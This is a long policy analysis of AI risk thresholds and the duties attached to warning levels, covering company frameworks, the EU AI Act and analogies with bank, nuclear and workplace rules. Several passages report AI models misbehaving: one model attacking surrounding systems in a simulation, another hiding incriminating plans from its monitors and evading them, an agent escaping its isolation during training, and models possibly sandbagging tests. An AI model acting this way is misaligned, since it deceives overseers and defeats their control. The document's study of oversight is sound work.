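Anthropic had trouble with its own thresholds well before 2026. In a review of the policy's first year, published in October 2024, it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised in 2023. Its techniques could not predict the size of such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". Some tests had also omitted basic methods for getting a model to perform at its best, and one round had finished three days late. In response to the delay, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. This may well have improved the tests, but the longer interval would raise the divisor in the worked example from 8.5 to about 14.

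The threshold for AI research, called AI R&D-4, was harder to apply. A model would reach it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but that ruling the threshold out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so as not to rely on the assessment alone.

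Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. Under the old policy, if a model had reached that threshold, the company would have had to develop a case identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how it had dealt with them. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic withdrew AI R&D-4 before judging any model to have crossed it, so no one can say how long the first warning preceded the crossing.

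The new threshold is not obviously easier to judge. METR's investigators estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate had a wide range and was relative to the year before, not to 2018 to 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. The two companies may really differ this much, or they may be measuring different things.

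Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because measurement was difficult, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the main justification as a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to build safeguards while its rivals did not, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

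The new policy dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. It also turned a commitment to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its commitment to ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do. It also promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it has decided to go ahead with its models, including some used only internally.

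Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible signal of danger. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends releasing the model would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and independent review of a Risk Report is required only in narrow circumstances.

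Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view partly because Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest about that than to leave in place a promise it would break. Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, which makes its new promises harder to trust. Williams and Freund agree, and add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

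That last point seems right, and it makes the episode less discouraging for an agreement between states than it first appears, because Anthropic abandoned a promise to act alone and a treaty would bind its rivals too. The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss. A government with a national champion to protect would have at least as strong a reason as a company to find that the champion's model was just below the line.

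Anthropic has continued to adjust the thresholds. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that the AI research threshold concerns progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and that the company remains free to pause. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier thresholds, which are easier to measure, may be sensible. This partly revives the idea behind its 2023 buffer, but as an option and without a specific number.

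### Whether the tests would catch a jump

Anthropic concluded in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance.

The record neither confirms nor refutes this doubt. In early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both correctly predicted that they would soon need stronger safeguards for biology, which reflects well on their tests and staff. But they made those forecasts during fairly steady progress, when a model's scores are a good guide to its successor's. With Deep Think, the nearest case to a sudden jump in capability, the alert came at the same time as the possible crossing, so it gave no advance warning. A model that deliberately did badly on tests would be even harder to catch. Google's assessment of Argon for weapons risks included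 a separate check for this.

The time between releases may matter as much as the size of the step from one model to the next. On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Four weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity. If Google had discovered with Argon that it needed new safeguards, and they had taken as long to build as those for ASL-3, they would have been ready at least six months after Carbon was introduced.

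## Attaching duties to each level below the red line

A warning level is useful only if someone has to act when a model reaches it. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies usually define the acceptable risk and companies often have to take a specific action at each level. They found that in AI, both the conditions and the responses are loosely defined, and meeting a condition may not lead to a response. Drafters who want firmer rules can choose from six main duties, listed here from lightest to heaviest.

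| Duty | Main cost | How quickly it acts |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent tests | Testers' time and computing power | Days to weeks, and only by revealing a problem sooner |
| Notice to an authority | Little, apart from the risk of a leak | Hours to days, if the authority is able to respond |
| Outside review | Access to an unreleased model, and often a later release | Weeks |
| Security upgrades | Engineering work and computing power | Weeks to months |
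| Limits on deployment | Lost sales and lost legitimate uses | Minutes to days for a model on the company's own servers |
| A pause | Idle chips and staff, and ground lost to rivals | Seconds to hours after the order |

OpenAI's experience in 2026 provides some evidence on the heavier duties. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company monitored far more of its models' activity during training. This took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also expected limits on its Astra model to block some legitimate work by organisations fixing their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI has since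 built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and also if the control itself fails.

The heaviest duty is therefore also the fastest to carry out, while security upgrades can take months. A regime can combine the two by requiring a developer to stop scaling up a model until the upgrade is ready. A promise to do this cut the divisor in the margin formula from 8.5 to 3.2.

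### Ladders for banks, reactors and workplaces

Under Basel III, the international bank rules, a bank's best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, must be at least 4.5% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The capital conservation buffer extends from that minimum up to 7%. A bank in the buffer can keep lending, but as its capital falls, it must retain a larger share of its profits instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks or bonuses.

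| Capital | Share of profits the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | None |
| 6.375% to 7% | 40% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

A bank at 6% that earned $100 million could pay out at most $40 million. The limit applies without any official having to decide, and it helps to fix the problem because the retained profits rebuild the bank's capital. Few of the AI duties help to fix the problem that triggers them. More frequent testing, for example, doesn't make a model safer.

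The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves more to judgment. Since 2000 it has used an action matrix, a table with five columns of increasing supervision. It gives a colour to each inspection finding and each routine indicator, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. A finding is green if the fault added less than one in a million to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red above that. One white finding moves a plant to the second column, where inspectors check that the owner has understood the cause. A yellow finding moves it to the third column, and several white findings in the same area of safety can do the same. A red finding moves it to the fourth, which brings a much larger inspection. The NRC does not let a plant in the fifth column operate.

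Workplace rules have a simpler set of levels. The US limit for silica dust, which scars the lungs, is 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over a working day. When exposure reaches half that, called the action level, an employer has to repeat the measurements every six months and offer medical checks to workers who breathe that much on 30 or more days a year.

Half the limit is a common choice for an action level, and it has a statistical basis. In the 1970s, US government scientists wanted employers to be 95% confident that a worker's exposure was over the limit on no more than 5% of days. If the employer has measured only one day, and daily exposures follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then

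action level = limit × exp(−3.29σ)

where σ is the day-to-day variation on that scale. The number 3.29 is twice the 1.645 in the fisheries rule. The employer has to allow once for having measured on an unusually good day, and once more for the days that are worse than typical. Half the limit is right when σ is about 0.21, which means that exposure typically varies by a factor of about 1.23 from day to day. If it varied by a factor of two, as it does in many workplaces, the action level would have to be about a tenth of the limit. One half is therefore a convention that suits steady conditions, and a drafter who borrowed it for AI would need evidence that test results were equally steady.

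### When the warning level becomes the real limit

In March 2020, as the pandemic began, supervisors in Europe and the United States encouraged banks to use their capital buffers and keep lending. Many banks were reluctant, and those close to their buffers treated the top of the buffer as the minimum. *Caution: do not cross!* (Couaillier and colleagues, 2022) used European loan records to separate banks' willingness to lend from firms' demand for credit, and found that banks with little room above their buffers cut their lending relative to other banks. *Un-used Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs during the Pandemic* (Berrospide, Gupta and Seay, 2021) found that U.S. banks close to their buffers reduced loan commitments to small and mid-sized firms more than other banks did.

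The test was imperfect because governments guaranteed loans and supported borrowers, and few banks suffered losses large enough to push them into their buffers. The payout rules were probably not the only deterrent, since banks also had reason to worry about how investors would react and how soon supervisors would want the buffer refilled. If so, a gentler first step alone would not have changed their behaviour.

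Whether it is harmful to avoid the zone below a red line depends on the zone's purpose. A bank's buffer exists to absorb losses in a crisis, so a bank that cuts lending to avoid using its buffer makes the crisis worse. An action level for workplace dust exists to limit exposure, so an employer who installs better ventilation to stay below it and avoid the required medical checks still serves the rule's purpose.

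How much society loses when developers treat a warning level as the real limit depends on the AI capability. For biological weapons, it might lose some help with legitimate biology, but probably much less than it would lose from a breach. The loss would be larger in cybersecurity, where defenders want many of the same skills as attackers. It would be very large for the hypothetical red line at 160 hours of software work, because developers would give up everything between the 19-hour warning level and that line, most of which the negotiators had meant to allow.

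A developer can also test less thoroughly or dispute the results to avoid a finding that its model has reached a warning level, rather than avoid developing the capability. This is the harmful kind of avoidance at any red line, and heavy duties encourage it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. The first warning level should therefore carry duties that are less burdensome than hiding the result, such as giving notice and testing more often, and the heavier duties should apply at a higher level.

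### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels with different duties. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate security while it develops the model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. For cyber capabilities, before large-scale use inside the company, it must also guard against the model itself misbehaving. For AI that speeds up AI research, the High level requires only the security measures. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards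 and security would be sufficient, it must "halt further development".

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the standard for High is too vague, since sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability. That seems fair. The levels differ mainly in when the duties start, and the framework gives outsiders little basis for judging whether OpenAI has fulfilled them.

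OpenAI's Astra model tested the upper level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later, initially limiting access to the most advanced cyber functions to a small group.

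The trigger worked well, because OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it was sure. But an inspector would have struggled to say whether the company had met the duty its own rule imposed. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, but it never halted development as a whole. Arguably no halt was due, because the controls of 7 August were the missing standard. But OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

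In a simulation of the test that led to the break-in, with the usual safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. The monitoring that OpenAI attached to the Critical level was therefore less reliable for the first model to reach that level.

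### Safety cases and emergency plans

Scientists from China and the West have proposed a firmer duty through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring them together to discuss extreme risks. Their September 2024 meeting in Venice focused on how to enforce red lines from an earlier dialogue (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024)). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for emergency preparedness, independent verification and a Safety Assurance Framework, under which developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross a red line. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. For more capable models, developers would submit a high-confidence safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community.

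The signatories ask for a safety case earlier than Google DeepMind does. DeepMind starts with a response plan at its alert threshold and requires a safety case only at the Critical level. Asking early makes sense if tests can reveal a danger but cannot show that a model is safe. But quantitative safety cases for AI would be difficult and slow to write. The signatories also did not settle where the thresholds should be or what a developer may do with a model while the scientists remain unconvinced.

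China already ties duties to warning levels for other emergencies. Officials can warn of natural disasters, accidents and public health threats at four levels, rising from blue through yellow and orange to red, and the duties at each level can begin before anything has gone wrong. At blue and yellow, officials activate emergency plans, step up monitoring and inform the public. At orange and red, they also put rescue teams on standby, prepare supplies and may move people out of danger.

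China's emergency management system so far covers AI only in part. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260, the technical standards committee, issued guidelines that sort incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity, but these levels don't measure what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues would also require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safety measures at each threshold. This would fit prevention and monitoring, the first two phases of Chinese emergency management, which come before response and recovery. An international agreement could probably use these existing phases, although China's current AI rules mostly concern harmful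 content and ordinary security.

### A bank-style buffer for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the Basel rules to models that AI companies use internally. The July proposal is for a voluntary pilot that could later become law. It has three measures. Effective Compute-at-Risk multiplies a model's training compute by scores for autonomy and reach to estimate how much damage the model could do if it were misaligned. The other two are how many hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure.

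Mehta's worked example is an imaginary research agent, Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one company. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its autonomy score is 0.70, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry, and its reach is 0.15, where 1 is the most widely deployed:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁵

But the company has disclosed only some of the tools the agent can use, so the scores are uncertain. Mehta takes the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25:

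3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, and Model X falls in it only because of the uncertainty. If the company disclosed enough to confirm the central scores, the model would drop out of that tier. This design is clever because it penalizes secrecy without anyone having to prove bad faith.

Model X has had 1,680 hours of adversarial testing, but Mehta weights those hours by the testers' independence and access. The company's own team did 1,200 hours, which count as 360. Outside contractors did 400, which count as 196, and a national institute with limited access did 80, which count as 32. The total is 588, below the floor of 1,000 for the strictest tier. The model's score for consistent behaviour is also too low, at 0.62 against a floor of 0.75. The company must therefore cut the agent off from most networks and stop it writing to the software pipeline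 until an independent audit. The company also can't add users or tools and must undergo another independent evaluation.

These thresholds are illustrative, and the formulas have weaknesses. The company could reach 1,000 weighted hours by adding about 1,370 hours by its own staff. The score alone would allow this, though the compulsory outside evaluation prevents it in the example. The relative scales are a bigger problem. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, Model X's autonomy score would halve and its upper estimate would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X would then leave the strictest tier even though it was no safer.

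Mehta does address some other kinds of gaming. Banks that use their own risk models cannot report risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives, and Mehta wants similar standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach. The proposal also sets a minimum reach for very capable models, so that a company cannot bring the risk close to zero by putting a model in an isolated environment. The Hugging Face break-in suggests this minimum is wise. Mehta concedes that the banking comparison has limits. For example, central banks can lend to a failing bank, but no one has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned model that has spread.

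### What a drafter has to settle

Automatic triggers suit duties that are easy to reverse, such as notice, extra tests or a short hold on further scaling. If such a trigger goes off by mistake, the developer loses days or weeks. Heavier duties need more judgment, but whoever exercises it should keep a record. The NRC's staff can depart from the action matrix only with approval from a senior official, who informs the commissioners. Mehta suggests letting a bad test result tighten the controls at once, while slower-moving averages set the usual level. It would make sense to relax the controls only after a public explanation.

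Each duty also needs a deadline. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026, staff had 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the activity stopped only after about two and a half hours. If the alert counted as serious, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Outsiders could tell that the first response was slow only because the deadline had been published.

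Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed a level. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. These arrangements can change without notice. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes. Outside testers don't solve the problem if they only advise. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that their work is of limited use when they can't verify that a model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen. A workable compromise might let either the developer or the regulator declare that a level has been crossed, but let only the regulator declare that it hasn't.

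The developer may contest the decision, and the rules that apply during the dispute matter more in AI than in nuclear power. The NRC hears a plant owner's objections before it makes a finding's colour final, which is reasonable because a reactor does not grow more powerful in the meantime. At METR's doubling time of 130.8 days, a model in continuous development would become about 1.6 times as capable during a 90-day dispute. The higher level's duties, or at least those that stop further growth in capability, should therefore apply until the dispute ends. OpenAI did something close to this when it treated "cannot rule out" as enough to act on.

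Drafters are most likely to forget the rules for moving back down a level. When a bank rebuilds its capital above the buffer, the limits on its payouts end automatically. An employer can stop measuring silica after two consecutive results below the action level, taken at least seven days apart. A nuclear plant can take much longer. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts entered the fourth column in September 2015 and returned to the first in March 2019, less than three months before it closed permanently. Its owner had announced the closure about six weeks after the downgrade, and blamed low power prices and rising costs.

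An AI model rarely loses a capability, so a developer usually has to show either that the original result was wrong or that the safeguards are now good enough. Two clean results from separate teams would be a sensible minimum for overturning the original result. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on an internal model built for long tasks in stages. After new kinds of failure, it withdrew access, wrote tests based on those failures and added monitoring, then restored limited access (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)).

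A rival's behaviour should not be a reason to relax the duties at any level. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to admit the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Those conditions are reasonable for a company acting alone, but in a treaty the same clause would let one state's breach lower everyone's duties.

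## Requiring notice before a model reaches a threshold

Notifying an authority burdens a developer less than most other duties, and the duty can begin before the model exists. The developer already knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, even though nobody can be certain what the model will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act relies on this to require advance notice, although its deadline is less strict than it appears.

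### The EU's two-week rule

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Article 51, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act forbids nothing at that level, so 10²⁵ works as a warning threshold. Article 52, in the European Commission's official text, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets Article 51's condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A July 2026 amendment to the Act left this duty unchanged.

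The two weeks can therefore start before the model crosses the threshold. In Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, lawmakers reasoned that developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the total compute before it starts pre-training, the long first stage in which a model gains its general abilities. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two weeks begin. If not, the developer has to keep checking, because a longer run or heavy fine-tuning could still take the model over. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

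One way to make the estimate is to multiply four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the running time in seconds, *H* each chip's top speed and *U* the share of that speed it achieves in practice. The developer must believe the result is accurate to within 30%. It has to count all compute that improves the model, including the compute it uses to generate private training data that it then discards. It can leave out tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model that the new one learns from (distillation).

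A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot base its argument on planned safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on its own initiative.

### How late a notice can arrive

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the top speed of an Nvidia H100. The cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it reaches the threshold in

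10²⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 million seconds ≈ 14.5 days

The latest lawful date for the notice then depends on when the two weeks start.

| Start of the two weeks | Latest notice | Compute used by then |
|---|---|---|
| The crossing itself | About 28 days into training | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| An estimate made the day before training | 13 days into training | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| An estimate made 30 days before training | 16 days before training | None |

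If the duty to notify began only when the model crossed the threshold, the Commission might not hear of the run until a month after it started, when the developer had used twice the threshold amount of compute. Counting from the developer's estimate is better, but it doesn't guarantee notice before training starts. A model trained on 100,000 chips would cross the threshold in about three days. If the developer made its estimate the day before training started, it could lawfully wait until day 13 of training to notify the Commission, by which time the run would have used 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

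A developer can also change its plan during training. A 12-day run on the smaller cluster would use 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If the developer decided on the last day to extend the run, its notice would be due on day 26.

Both problems have simple solutions. The duty to give notice should apply to the plan, and the notice should be due a fixed time before training starts, such as 30 days. The level that triggers a notice should also allow for the 30% error in the estimate, as a factory's guard band allows for an imprecise gauge. Dividing 10²⁵ by 1.3 would set that level at about 7.7 × 10²⁴, so the 12-day plan would have required a notice from the start.

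### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had a duty to notify since August 2025, but the rules became enforceable only on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of these powers explicitly allows the Commission to stop a training run.

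The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

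It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that its developer never means to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that such models may escape the Act, which excludes models used for research before they go on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, replies that companies cannot assume this. The guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with pre-training, which helps when the developer intends to sell the model but doesn't settle the question for other models. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. A notice of the training run could have alerted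 the AI Office to the model's existence, though the break-in itself would be a matter for incident reporting.

### Other designs

The United States covered planned training runs before the EU did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about current or planned work on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The 20,000-chip cluster would need almost five months to reach that threshold. Companies also had to report how they protected the weights and what they found when they tried to make the models misbehave. A separate rule required reports on very large computing clusters, regardless of their intended use. This was a useful addition to reports on planned training, because a developer can change its plans for a cluster faster than anyone can build one. President Trump revoked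 the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53 covers internal use, where the EU rule is least clear. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries describe models that already exist, so they give no warning of a training run, and the state doesn't receive the assessments themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says the law's purpose is to produce evidence for later policy and reports that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

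A draft Senate bill would override these state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such disclosure could reveal an acceleration in AI research that a count of operations would miss.

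South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above that threshold must manage risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, mainly so that officials can control content. Planning a training run doesn't trigger either duty, although Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that used training compute to help identify "critical AI".

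Companies' own promises to give notice apply later, once a model has reached a threshold. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found such promises from two of the five big American developers it examined. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed protections stronger than ASL-2, the level below the ASL-3 protections it activated for Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to share" information, and only if a model had reached a Critical level and posed a material risk to public safety that safeguards had not reduced. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

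The strictest version is in the draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ before starting them.

| Design | What triggers the notice | When the authority can first hear |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, used or expected | Before training |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | A current or planned run above 10²⁶ | Before training |
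| California's SB 53 | An assessment of risk from internal use | Usually once a model exists |
| Anthropic's promise | A model that needs more than ASL-2 | After testing |
| Google DeepMind's promise | A Critical level with unreduced risk | After testing |
| Draft treaty | A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Before training |

### What a notice should contain

Under the Commission's guidelines, a notice need only include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it. This is enough to classify a model but not to prepare for it. A notice meant to keep a model from crossing a red line would need several more items.

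| Item | What the authority would use it for |
|---|---|
| Estimated compute, with method and range of error | Checking the figure against chip records or cloud bills |
| Start date, and expected date of crossing | Scheduling its own tests |
| Location and owner of the chips | Confirming that the run matches the notice |
| Forecast scores on the tests for each red line | Judging how much of the margin the model may use up |
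| Security of the weights, and date of any upgrade | Spotting a lead time longer than the training run |
| Planned use inside the company | Covering models that the developer may never release |

The forecasts are the most valuable addition. The EU expects them only from a developer that contests the classification. This seems backwards, because the authority most needs a forecast when everyone agrees that a model is dangerous.

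Notices should go to a single national office whose staff can run tests and keep secrets. The EU's AI Office fits this description, apart from its size. An emergency agency such as California's is well placed to organise a disaster response but would need outside help to question a forecast. Notices between states raise separate problems of trust.

Notices also go out of date, so the developer should send an update if its compute estimate rises by more than 30%, if it brings the start date forward or moves the run to other chips, or if a test result during training is well above the forecast. A final update after training should give the actual compute and scores, so that regulators can set the size of the margin based on how far off past forecasts were.

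The authority should have 30 days to respond, and if it doesn't, the developer should be free to start training. In that time, the authority could ask questions, arrange to test the model partway through training or, with written reasons, require better security first. If the forecast puts the model over a red line, the authority should also be able to impose a short hold, and the developer should be able to appeal. A developer that files its notice only when its chips are ready would leave them idle during the wait. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 idle chips would cost about $29 million over 30 days. A developer that files when it reserves the chips would usually avoid this cost.

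### Objections to notice

Critics of these rules can point out that training compute no longer tracks capability closely. With a threefold gain in efficiency each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in late 2023 would now need only about 3.7 × 10²³, and its developer would not have to notify anyone. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A small model can also gain skills through distillation from a very large one, and the small model's developer need not count the large model's compute.

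Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, while capability tests decide which safeguards a model needs. This is a good defence of a notice duty, since a needless notice is a small burden. Their advice to count only pre-training compute is less convincing now. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, but developers have since put far more into later stages of training, so the EU's broader count is now the safer choice.

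A compute threshold can also be too low, because falling costs bring more companies over it every year. France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold to spare local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The European Commission describes the figure as "currently under review" in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made that review a priority for the year but put off work on the systemic-risk criteria. This order is unfortunate, because a higher threshold would relieve small firms but would not catch dangerous models trained with little compute. A second trigger would do more by requiring developers to give notice if they forecast that a model would reach a warning threshold, whatever its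 compute.

Forecasts are easy to dispute, and a developer that wants to avoid attention can make a low one. The compute trigger reduces this risk because an outsider can check chips and running time. The final update also helps because it would expose a developer whose forecasts were always too low. The EU rule shares a weakness with Mehta's relative scores, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice. A developer could argue that the rule no longer covers a dangerous model because rivals have overtaken it.

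Notices also expose commercial plans. A competitor who saw the compute and start date could estimate how much a company is spending and when to expect its next model, and a file of notices from every leading developer would attract spies. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep what it learns confidential. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, and it could reasonably leave a model off that list until release. The authority doesn't need the training code, data or weights to read a notice, so it shouldn't collect them at that stage. Some risk of a leak would remain, but cloud companies and chip suppliers already know much of this about their customers.

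## Giving other states advance notice, as military agreements do

A developer's notice to its own regulator gives the regulator time to prepare, while notice between rival states mainly prevents mistakes. A state that is about to test a missile or hold a large military exercise tells its rival first, so that the rival doesn't take the test or exercise for an attack. Once such notices are routine, an unannounced test or exercise looks suspicious.

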